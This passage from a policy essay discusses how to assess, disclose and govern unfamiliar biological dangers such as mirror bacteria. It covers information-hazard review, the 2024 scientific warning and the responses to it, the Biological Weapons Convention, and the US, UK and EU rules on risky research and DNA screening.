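For the confidential check, Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much the information would add to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to find is the most hazardous to release. They also advise treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a severe danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

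RAND's biosecurity centre has turned questions like these into a procedure for its own projects, which are policy research, not laboratory work. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) ask each project's leader to fill in a short form, which usually takes less than half an hour, before the project is approved. The leader completes a longer form within eight weeks of the start, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner, and repeats both forms before publication. Managers review the answers and make the final decision, and they can consult independent experts from inside and outside the organisation.

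The repeated checks are useful because a hazard may become apparent only after the work begins. The weak point is the opening question, where the project's leader states whether the work is likely to produce hazardous information. A leader who answers "no" can skip the rest of the first form if the managers agree. This works if the leader recognises the danger, but the synthetic biologists who proposed mirror cells in 2019 could honestly have answered "no". An outsider from another discipline should read at least a sample of the "no" answers.

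Atanda and colleagues also have staff score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and look up the result in a grid. They warn that a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance can get the same score, although the second implies 100 times the expected harm. Unforeseen threats are likely to fall in the part of the grid where the probability is tiny but very uncertain and the consequences are enormous. Atanda and colleagues recommend estimating expected harm directly in such cases.

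#### Asking critics to refute the concern

In the second stage, the organiser asks critics to find the flaw, not just whether they are worried. The mirror-life organisers did this, and Smith said that the critics' failure to find a flaw did much to overcome his scepticism. A good refutation saves everyone a lot of trouble, so the organiser should treat it as a success and pay the critic accordingly.

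Confidentiality makes it harder to choose critics. A danger like mirror life becomes apparent only when somebody combines facts from several fields, so at least a few critics from different disciplines need to see the whole argument and talk to one another. The organiser can decide whom to invite by first asking specialists, such as immunologists, narrow questions without revealing the idea behind them.

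The critics should also include some people the organiser does not know. If they all come from the organiser's circle, they may repeat the first reviewers' mistakes, and the second stage would then remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

### Which experiments are safe

Officials tend to ask for evidence, not just a theoretical argument, before they restrict research. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which the research that would inform policy might also make mirror life easier to create, or give officials false reassurance. Fady, Winthrope and their two colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank where Moulange worked when he gave his interview.

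Fady and colleagues' framework separates research that improves preparedness from research that brings mirror life closer, based on what each gap in knowledge currently prevents. Some gaps only prevent governments from preparing, and filling them is useful. Many others are technical obstacles to building a mirror organism, so filling them to measure the risk would also increase it. An accompanying spreadsheet lists questions that they consider safe to study. The same test would work for other unfamiliar threats, but somebody has to understand the science well enough to tell an obstacle from a harmless gap.

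Smith describes a safer way to learn about defences against mirror bacteria. By the laws of physics, a mirror organism in a mirror environment would behave just like an ordinary organism in an ordinary one, so researchers can study many questions with ordinary bacteria, without making the dangerous mirror kind. Few other threats are likely to have such a convenient substitute.

He doubts that a handful of experiments could show that mirror bacteria are safe, because the term covers a class of possible organisms and a reassuring result for one would be weak evidence about the rest. He also argues for pausing first and studying later, because scientists cannot take back dangerous knowledge once they have it, and they can resume the work if it turns out to be safe.

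The argument for pausing is strong when the possible harm is irreversible, but it understates the harm a pause can do. Research teams break up, funders move on, and patients may wait longer for a medicine. The argument could also justify pausing almost anything if imagining a catastrophe were enough. The earlier stages matter because a concern should survive serious criticism before it delays anyone's work.

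A funder can make its decisions in stages. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, a commentary published by the University of Kent, the workshop organisers David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which regulators would reassess the research. Choosing the milestones in advance should make it harder for an excited team to argue that its latest result is not one of them.

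### Why the mirror-life group published

The scientists who investigated mirror bacteria had to decide whether a public warning would do more harm than good. Smith was most convinced by the argument that the world was already on course to make mirror bacteria. Well-meaning researchers had treated them as a long-term goal. Without a warning, those researchers would either have succeeded or have noticed the danger much later, with less time to deal with it. Mark Davis, an immunologist who signed the article, similarly told Stanford University (2024) that scientists might be able to make mirror organisms in 10 or 20 years and should discuss them before then.

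According to the group's technical report, success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. People who wanted to cause a catastrophe would struggle to do that alone, but might be able to finish a job that respectable laboratories had nearly completed. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws the same conclusion, that the way to stop such people is "to not do their work for them". On this view, a public warning gives them some help but denies them far more by discouraging laboratories from doing the work.

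The group could have warned only the few laboratories and funders involved. That would have attracted less attention, but it would not have reached scientists who took up the idea later or governments that might want to regulate it. *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable only if people have "common knowledge" of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that scientists strengthen public trust when they explain such risks openly. They can also explain which research can continue, such as the chemical synthesis of single mirror molecules.

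There are serious objections to publishing the article. Smith says he now worries most about malicious actors, who can read it too. It is a clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, since people who want to cause the greatest possible harm can learn from it that leading scientists consider one particular organism extraordinarily dangerous. The technical obstacles may also shrink, and nobody can withdraw the warning if they do. Lewis and colleagues advise judging information by how hazardous it will become as well as how hazardous it is now, and advances in AI could make a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project much smaller.

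Esvelt, who helped write the warning, had said in the podcast interview that he feared one well-meaning scientist would describe a risky technique, another would warn the world about it, and a third would try it to see whether the warning was right. He was less worried about gene drives, because they are "slow, obvious and easily countered". Mirror bacteria might not be easy to counter, so the case for publishing has to rest on how hard they are to make.

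Others object to how the group presented its conclusions. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans et al., 2025) complains that the article in *Science* hardly explains where acceptable research ends. Readers could take it to allow everything short of the finished organism, or to ban any work that could someday contribute to one, which could hold back much of biochemistry. Some participants at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wanted research to narrow the differences between experts' assessments before anyone chose measures for reducing the risk.

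The decision to publish still looks right given what the group knew in 2024. The people closest to making mirror bacteria were academic scientists who were likely to listen to a warning. Smith says that Kate Adamala and a few others from the 2019 grant for mirror cells helped write the warning. The obstacles to making mirror bacteria also gave governments time to act. Neither would be true of a threat that one skilled person could create cheaply next year. A warning would reach people who might misuse it as quickly as those who could act on it, so the investigators would have a much stronger reason to keep it private.

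### Between publishing and silence

The people who know about the idea should agree in advance to decide together whether to disclose it. If ten people know and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. But if every member has a veto over disclosure, the most cautious person decides for everyone, and defenders may never hear about a danger they could have prevented. A majority vote, with an outside adviser to challenge it, avoids both problems.

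The group also has choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Atanda and colleagues list four outcomes for a project, ranging from no restrictions to not doing the research. In between, researchers can publish their findings without the methods or sensitive data, or share the results only with selected people who need them. In a 2025 Microsoft-led study of DNA-order screening, Wittmann and colleagues set a useful precedent by warning the affected companies before publication and restricting access to the sensitive data.

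Jonas Sandbrink, the other guest on the podcast, compares restricted access to the rules for medical records. Researchers who want to study patients' data must show who they are and why they need it, and he thinks the same could apply to the genomes of some dangerous viruses. Esvelt goes further, suggesting that scientists could leave out a critical part of such a genome, because most work on vaccines and drugs does not need it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) argues that in most of biology, openness probably helps society deal with biological threats, and that only a small part of the research needs tighter control.

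Restrictions work less well when the hazard is an idea, since anyone who has heard it can repeat it. They also depend on the people who hold the information to keep it secret. Esvelt acknowledges that in some countries, an official who keeps a confidential list of hazards may have to report those hazards to the government. One expert told Atanda and colleagues that information is very difficult to control after it is shared with a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

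A decision to withhold information should be reviewed after a year or two, because the information can become more hazardous as a technique gets cheaper, or less hazardous once a treatment exists or somebody else has published it. The group should record what it withheld and why, and name someone to start the review. Otherwise, members may move to other jobs, and a danger they understood well could become an unknown known again.

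## Getting a scientific warning to people who can act

Investigators who decide to disclose a danger still have to find someone who will act on it. There needs to be an office that receives warnings and has a mandate to check whether they are right. Its findings then have to reach someone who can change a budget, a permit or a law. Everyone involved should agree beforehand which findings will lead to action, because otherwise each report can lead to a request for another one.

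The mirror-life warning is a fairly easy test of these arrangements. Eminent scientists issued it and published their reasoning in full, and no research group was still openly trying to make the organism. Officials who respond slowly to such a warning will probably respond even more slowly when obscure scientists warn them about a profitable technology.

### Who received the warning

The 38 scientists briefed many officials before they published in December 2024. Stephen Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that David Relman spoke to policymakers at the White House, members of the defence community and the US National Security Agency, while others met with NIH and NSF. John Glass says they also briefed the UN, the British and Singaporean governments and research funders from Brazil, but reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

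The scientists chose these audiences themselves. A group with two Nobel laureates can get a meeting at the White House, but a doctoral student who noticed the same problem in 2019 would probably not have known whom to contact. Kate Adamala writes in Issues in Science and Technology that her own team went ahead with mirror cells because there was "no mechanism in place to caution us" about fields it knew nothing of. She thinks the scientists were lucky to catch the problem in time, and she wants researchers either to learn to spot such concerns or to have a colleague with the right expertise review their work early.

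Public pressure did not make up for the missing mechanism. Newspapers covered the warning and then moved on. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago who had heard about it in advance, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came.

### Two years of responses

- December 2024: The scientists published their warning in *Science*.
- January 2025: British officials held an expert roundtable. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on the discussion that appeared in June, urges a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can replicate itself.
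- February 2025: A conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. It produced a statement calling for ways to prevent the creation of mirror life, and by April 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it.
- June 2025: The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted what it describes as the first international conference on the risks of mirror microorganisms.
- By October 2025: Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety had examined the scientists' analysis and supported its key findings, as Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025). Scientists had also met in Manchester in September to discuss where research should stop.
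- 5 February 2026: WHO published its questions and answers. They recommend no new rule and refer governments to WHO's existing guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences.
- 9 March 2026: The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international action, such as a dedicated global forum, to define "red lines" and strengthen monitoring well before mirror life becomes feasible.
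- By April 2026: UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.
- July 2026: RAND published a strategy for the US government. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise it to work with China on shared restraint and to commit itself never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.
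- November 2026: Glickstein and four RAND colleagues published an introductory guide for policymakers who might meet the subject for the first time in a briefing.

This list includes fewer independent checks than its length suggests. The Institut Pasteur organised its conference jointly with the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which scientists who wrote the warning had helped to found. Relman signed the warning and co-wrote the Carnegie commentary. WHO's account of the risk draws heavily on the *Science* article, and Kalra and colleagues treated the scientists' assessment as sufficient reason to plan, without testing it again. The German review is worth more than another conference statement because a standing committee outside the group examined the argument and reached much the same view.

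### Statements, money and law

None of these steps is binding. The British note is explicitly not government policy, WHO and the UN board can only advise, and no state has to observe the moratorium that UNESCO's committee recommended. The BWC bans making any organism for use as a weapon, but the scientists were mostly worried about peaceful research.

Research funders have come closest to setting a rule. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. According to Ireland, several US funders have made similar commitments, and some have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid work that would enable mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

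Funders can refuse to support the work without legislation, and this could be effective because the work would be so expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that mirror bacteria might be created in less than ten years with an investment of $500 million to $1 billion, which few organisations could afford. But they warn that a researcher can look for another funder. If 20 organisations could afford the work and each promised not to fund it, with an independent 95 percent chance of keeping that promise, the chance that all 20 would keep it is about 36 percent.

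Laws could close some of these gaps. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) mentions two ideas under discussion, a ban through the BWC and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. Under such limits, a customer might still buy a few mirror genes but nothing close to a whole genome. To write either law, legislators would have to decide how far research may go.

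### Where research should stop

In Issues in Science and Technology, John Evans and four colleagues, two of them synthetic biologists, compare the problem to a slippery slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of mirror bacteria at the bottom. They suggest five places on the slope where society could put a barrier, stop and reconsider. Two of these concern the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

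| Possible barrier | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | It stops work long before mirror life | It blocks useful research unrelated to mirror life |
| Building a mirror ribosome | A laboratory would know when it had crossed the line, and a mirror cell could not live without one | It may rule out a better way of making some medicines |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Nothing counts as a cell without an enclosure | By then scientists and companies may have invested too much to stop |
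| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | The public already understands the danger of things that copy themselves | There is little reason to come this close without going further |
| Making a mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | It would keep the organism out of the environment | It relies on containment, and Glass calls perfect containment "a myth" |

Evans and colleagues think a good barrier is clear and means something to ordinary people. A proposed rule that would allow human gene editing only for "serious" diseases fails this test, because people disagree about whether deafness, for example, is serious. Their model is the line between editing the cells of a living patient and making changes that children inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years, although He Jiankui crossed it in 2018. The line made his violation obvious, but a single violation with a self-replicating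 mirror organism could be enough to cause the harm the barrier is meant to prevent.

For this reason Sebastian Oehm, a biologist who runs a company working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that nobody should set the limit on research just short of the worst outcome. A RAND scientist who replied to Evans and colleagues goes further. He wants a "firebreak" wide enough that malicious groups could not cross it alone, and he accepts that this might sacrifice some beneficial research.

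Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome. Adamala considers it a natural place to stop because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu disagrees because he sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, and because mirror ribosomes might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made one but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. WHO says only that some scientists regard it as a red line.

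Evans and colleagues do not endorse any barrier, though they say the mirror ribosome could serve as the prohibited step for now. That seems the best provisional choice, because it would not restrict ordinary biology and chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a ribosome. But outsiders would learn of a violation only if the laboratory told them, so funders would need to ask about it in their grant conditions.

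Fady suggests starting with a less contentious step, a global moratorium on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror cells. It would be easy to agree on because nobody is known to be doing such research, but for the same reason it would change little. It also would not cover a team that built a mirror ribosome to make drugs. Oehm says that work already under way is eroding some of the possible limits on research, so the question may be settled by default if the debate goes on for long.

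### Acting before the evidence is complete

James Smith makes the main argument for an early halt, which is that governments can lift a pause but nobody can withdraw published knowledge. Asilomar is some evidence that pauses do end, since 16 months after the meeting NIH issued rules under which the work could continue.

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror life with nuclear weapons. When six governments agreed in January 1946 to propose a UN commission on atomic energy, the US had already used the bomb, and other countries wanted to keep the option of having one. The main treaties limiting nuclear weapons came in 1963 and 1970 and only partly succeeded. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet and offer few obvious benefits, so governments would give up less by forbidding them. Kalra and colleagues add that laws and treaties take so long that work on them should start now, alongside the scientific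 discussions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a danger would cause $50 trillion in damage if it is real, and that a narrow pause would certainly prevent it but cost $5 billion in delayed benefits. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.01 percent. A broad pause that costs $500 billion is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 1 percent. If other countries don't pause, and either pause therefore has only a one in ten chance of preventing the harm, the thresholds rise to 0.1 and 10 percent.

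The case against making the organism itself is therefore very strong. It is weaker for earlier steps toward it, because halting those would sacrifice more useful work and do less to prevent harm. Kevin Esvelt, who wants the work paused perhaps indefinitely, told Ornes that losing humanity's entire future is not worth "any small fraction of the economy". But if the possible loss is that large, the same reasoning would justify a pause for almost any imagined catastrophe, so attempts to refute the warning have to come first.

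Some scientists think the probability is low. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He says that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He considers drug-resistant natural pathogens the greater danger. Antibiotics might help hospital patients, but WHO doubts that anyone could fully protect crops and wildlife.

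Andrew Ellington doubts that mirror bacteria would compete well with natural ones, and in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* he questioned raising an alarm so early. He has also said that risk assessment is very difficult because so much is unknown, and that he wants the discussion to continue. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to resolve some of the disagreement. The grants are for studying immune responses to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without making anything close to the bacteria themselves.

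Other critics mainly worry that restrictions would hinder useful research. Participants at the British roundtable warned that progress on drugs and new materials could stop if a government banned everything called "mirror life". Zhu would rather have general guidelines for all synthetic molecules and organisms with unnatural components than special rules for mirror ones. Evans and colleagues note that precaution often becomes a way to stop science altogether.

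They favour going forward in stages and reassessing at each barrier. Kalra and colleagues think this kind of adaptive governance offers little protection, because there are "few reliable early warning signs" and the first successful experiment may come too late for any response. Both views could be right about different stages of the research. A mirror ribosome would be a clear warning sign if the laboratory announced it, but a secret project would give no such warning, and reassessing after the first living mirror cell would be too late.

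### Why the BWC has no scientists of its own

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no permanent body to assess a scientific warning sent to it. Governments negotiated it in the early 1970s without inspectors or a standing organisation. They agreed instead to hold review conferences, usually about every five years, which consider new science among many other matters. In the 1990s they began negotiating a protocol to add inspections and an organisation to run them. The US rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Since 2006 the convention has had a small support unit, which organises meetings but has no mandate to judge science.

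In 2022 the member states created a working group to strengthen the convention and asked it to develop a mechanism for reviewing science. Diplomats have considered an open body to which every state could send experts, a small panel of selected scientists, and a hybrid in which a small group would prepare reports for an open meeting. The open body would give every government a say but could turn scientific questions into diplomatic ones. A small panel would work faster, but governments without a member on it might distrust its findings. The hybrid is meant to combine the advantages of both, but it adds a stage to the process.

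The group met for its ninth and second-to-last session in August 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports measurable progress on the science mechanism, including on how often the mechanism would report. States remained deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, as developing countries have long demanded, while others defended their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

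The dispute about transfers can hold up the science body because the convention works by consensus and the group has to report on seven subjects, from scientific review to verification. A government that has no objection to scientific advice can still withhold agreement on it to gain something on another subject. Russia and others have also long wanted a binding agreement on verification, which makes a package of smaller measures harder to agree on.

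The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days of negotiation left. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if delegates agreed on a science mechanism that week, they could only recommend it to the review conference in 2027.

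### Four possible homes for scientific early warning

| Home | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC science body | Slow, with yearly reports and consensus decisions | Limited, because governments would shape its membership or conclusions | Only what governments volunteer | Can recommend measures that members then have to put into law |
| WHO | 14 months in the case of mirror life | Moderate, with outside advisers but governments in charge | Little | Guidance, mainly to health ministries |
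| National unit | Could be weeks | Depends on the law that creates it | Good in its own country | Can influence permits and grants directly, but only at home |
| Independent scientific panel | Years to create, then perhaps a year for each report | High, if governments do not choose its topics | Little | None of its own |

The BWC body's one advantage over the others would be that governments would find it harder to dismiss an assessment they had taken part in. It would suit a danger ten years away, but a yearly report is too slow for one that might arrive within months. The treaty's focus on weapons also makes it an awkward place to discuss a well-meaning academic project.

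WHO covers accidents as well as attacks, and its advisory group on the misuse of the life sciences helped with the mirror-life document. Its strongest legal powers concern diseases already spreading, not organisms that nobody has made. Damage to crops and ecosystems is also partly outside its remit.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board is the closest existing body to an independent panel. It dates from August 2023 and has 15 scientists, eight of them external experts, according to the UN's *JP Science and Diplomacy Annual Narrative Report 2025* (2026). The board says its members set priorities on the Secretary-General's advice. Each brief involves extensive consultation, and the one on mirror life appeared almost 15 months after the warning. Other briefs cover subjects as varied as deep-sea mining and nuclear reactors. A dedicated panel could respond faster, but governments would first have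 to create it. For artificial intelligence, the UN launched an advisory body in 2023, which proposed a scientific panel. The General Assembly established one in August 2025, but Guterres still had to nominate its 40 members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

Germany's biosafety committee is a working example of a national unit. It began in 1978 and gained a legal basis in 1990. It has twelve scientific experts and eight members from other parts of society, including trade unions, according to BVL's *Central Committee on Biological Safety*. A federal ministry appoints them for three years, and the German states obtain the committee's opinion on genetic engineering in the two highest safety categories, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House. The committee therefore has a regular route to the people who issue permits, which the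 other bodies lack. But its main job is to assess genetically modified organisms, not to look for unfamiliar dangers, and its listed fields include ecology but not immunology. A scientific early-warning unit would need money to bring in whichever specialists a case required.

A government that wants results soon should start with a national unit, because it can create one without anyone else's consent and give its staff security clearance. The law should let the unit choose its own topics and publish its conclusions, except for hazardous details, so that ministers cannot suppress an unwelcome finding. Rival countries may still suspect that the unit's warnings are meant to hold back their research. Kalra and colleagues consider trust between the US and China essential for dealing with mirror life. An independent panel with members from both countries could check the work of national units.

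Even a good unit will achieve little if nobody has agreed what should happen after it reports. The UN board's call for red lines shows that there was still no such agreement 15 months after the mirror-life warning. A government could set a rule for public funders in advance. If the unit and its outside critics could not refute a warning of severe and irreversible danger within 90 days, funders would make no new grants for the narrowest line of work leading to that danger. The pause would lapse after a year unless the unit gave reasons to renew it, which would limit the harm from a false alarm. Under such a rule, Esvelt could have taken his concern to the unit in February 2022, when he described it to Relman over dinner, and a pause could have begun about two and a half years before the article appeared in *Science*.

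## Writing rules for threats that are not on a list

A pause on grants can begin only after someone raises a concern. Until then, researchers must work out from the rules' wording whether a project needs review. A drafter can base a rule on a named agent, a type of experiment, a property of whatever the researcher is making, or the purpose of the work.

| Basis of the rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What it misses |
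|---|---|---|---|
| Named agent | The organism or toxin is on a list | The officials who keep the list | Anything new or not yet listed |
| Type of experiment | The work could produce a result that the rule describes | The researcher, then the institution and the funder | Results that nobody thought to describe, and dangers that the researcher does not recognise |
| Property or function | The thing has a stated feature, such as the ability to replicate | Reviewers who know enough science to judge the feature | Harm from a feature that nobody asks about |
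| Purpose | The holder has no peaceful justification | Governments, prosecutors and courts | Accidents and well-meaning projects |

A list of named agents leaves little to interpret. The other approaches need more judgement, and it matters a great deal who exercises it.

### Purpose: Article I of the BWC

Article I of the BWC covers any biological agent or toxin that somebody holds without a peaceful justification, so it does not need amending when a new kind of organism appears. A weapon made from mirror bacteria would violate it just as one made from anthrax would.

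Purposes are hard to tell apart because the same research can support a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention has no inspectors, so each government judges its own laboratories. The essay *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* quotes a 1983 warning by Susan Wright and Robert Sinsheimer that the distinction between "peaceful" research and biological weapons "could quietly disappear". Article I also does not apply to honest mistakes. The synthetic biologists who proposed mirror cells in 2019 were not violating it, because their purpose was peaceful.

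### Types of experiment: from the Fink report to the 2026 policy

In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University synthesised poliovirus. This helped prompt a 2004 National Research Council report, usually called the Fink report, which highlighted seven types of experiment and led to the creation of the federal board that advises the US government on biosecurity. A rule based on experiments can cover work that makes a harmless organism dangerous, even if that organism is on no list. But the committee chose experiments that were already feasible or that relied on advances it "could anticipate occurring in the near future" (quoted in *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?*), so the seven types were a list of foreseeable dangers.

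*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets out the current US rules. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are greater harm from an agent, disrupted immunity or immunisation, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, a changed range of hosts, a more susceptible host population, and the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the first outcome, so this work can no longer receive federal funding.

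The U.S. Government describes "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) likewise describes a change in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

The lead researcher first states in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If so, the researcher and a committee of at least five qualified people at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. An agency considering funding such a project sends the assessment to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should reply within 90 days where practicable. That body advises whether the work can go ahead without producing any of the seven outcomes.

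Without the footnote, the policy's general wording might not have stopped the 2019 mirror-cell grant. The policy counts an outcome as potential only if experts in the relevant science would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and in 2019 the experts building synthetic cells saw no danger in mirror bacteria. As with RAND's form for hazardous information, the applicants could honestly have answered "no".

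Under the policy, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of such answers each year. If it audited the full 25 percent and its reviewers recognised an unfamiliar danger half the time, they would catch one mistaken answer in eight. Their success would also depend on their expertise. The policy requires expertise in more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement, but it does not name immunology or ecology. The body can add other fields, and the history of mirror bacteria is a good reason to add those two.

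### Properties: the synthetic-cell framework

Synthetic cells are cell-like systems that scientists assemble from molecules. Some are simple containers that cannot copy themselves, while others contain a genome and might eventually reproduce. A 2026 report by the National Academies proposed a framework for assessing synthetic cells by their properties. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Gillum, Carr and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends that framework, but it is not an independent test because one co-author, Trisha Tucholski, works at the National Academies.

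Under NIH's existing guidelines, reviewers judge an experiment largely by where its genetic sequences come from and how dangerous the parent organism is, but a synthetic cell may have no parent organism. Under the National Academies' framework, reviewers instead start by asking whether the system contains genetic material and whether it can replicate. They then consider how it would behave outside the laboratory, including how long it would persist, how it would interact with living things, whether it could evolve and whether somebody could misuse it. The report has 11 core questions and applies the framework to eight cases.

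Gillum and colleagues give examples of how rules based on categories can go wrong. Two synthetic cells designed to sense pollution might persist equally well in the environment but face different reviews because only one contains nucleic acids (DNA or RNA). Reviewers also tend to treat cells that cannot replicate as low-risk, even though one designed to clean up pollution may need to persist outdoors for a long time.

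This approach would probably have worked better than the others in 2019. A mirror bacterium would contain genetic material and could replicate, so a reviewer would have had to describe its interactions with living things. That would have given the reviewer a reason to call an immunologist or an ecologist, even if nobody yet suspected a catastrophe.

But some of the questions may be hard to answer early in a project. For example, whether a system could evolve depends on conditions that researchers may not yet be able to measure. Gillum and colleagues therefore want reviewers to return to the questions as the work develops. They also include 16 questions about benefits, one of which is whether the feature that makes a system useful could also make it dangerous. The framework is advisory and does not specify which answers should stop a project. The National Academies found that many of the risks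 of synthetic cells are comparable to those of chemicals and ordinary engineered organisms, so most answers should be unremarkable.

US biosafety rules may soon broaden in a similar way. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines on genetic engineering with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed in October.

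### What followed the calls to look beyond lists

In studies published in 2006 and 2018, the National Academies urged governments to look beyond lists of agents. The US replaced its list-based policy on risky research only in 2026, and the studies may not deserve much of the credit. The new policy came from a presidential order issued in response to fears of laboratory accidents, which had grown since COVID-19. A month before the policy's release, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) still described the country's biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

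The rules on synthetic DNA began to change earlier. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps that began after the poliovirus experiment. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. By 2023 the health department had widened its attention to "sequences of concern", which include sequences that may contribute to harm if placed in a new genetic setting (Federal Register, 2023).

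A 2024 federal framework was to make the same change in two stages, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains. Suppliers would first compare orders with sequences from agents on official lists. From October 2026, they would also check for sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even from unlisted organisms. A presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework before the second stage began.

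### The law on DNA orders in late 2026

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 |
| Who must follow it | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU |
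| Penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | None | Up to 5 percent of annual global revenue |
| Status | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 | Published | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The US policy requires certified suppliers to check both orders and customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It also requires benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening programs and maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them.

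Combining a list with an algorithm is a compromise between matching names and judging function. The National Research Council found in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict an organism's properties from its sequence, which is still a reason to keep named sequences in the standard. Judging function lets screeners apply what biologists have learned about one organism to another that is not on any list, but only if somebody has studied the function.

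The policy applies only through federal funding, but an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens is funded from other sources. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to write screening regulations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill so that binding rules cover every supplier, whoever the customer is.

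Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect foreign suppliers to comply with US regulation to keep their American customers, and think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The US buys about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA.

The main argument for a common European law is that national screening rules differ or do not exist, according to the Council of the EU's text of the proposal. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes a planned advisory group that would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The group could help keep the law current if it can prompt changes to the screening rules.

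The screening provisions are a small part of a bill that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes mainly as support for the biotechnology industry. Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions had not properly begun in mid-2026. Disputes over other parts of a bill can also delay screening. Mehta and Hopkins report that New Zealand's proposed screening requirement stalled because of a dispute over the bill's provisions on genetically modified organisms.

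### The same problem in AI safety frameworks

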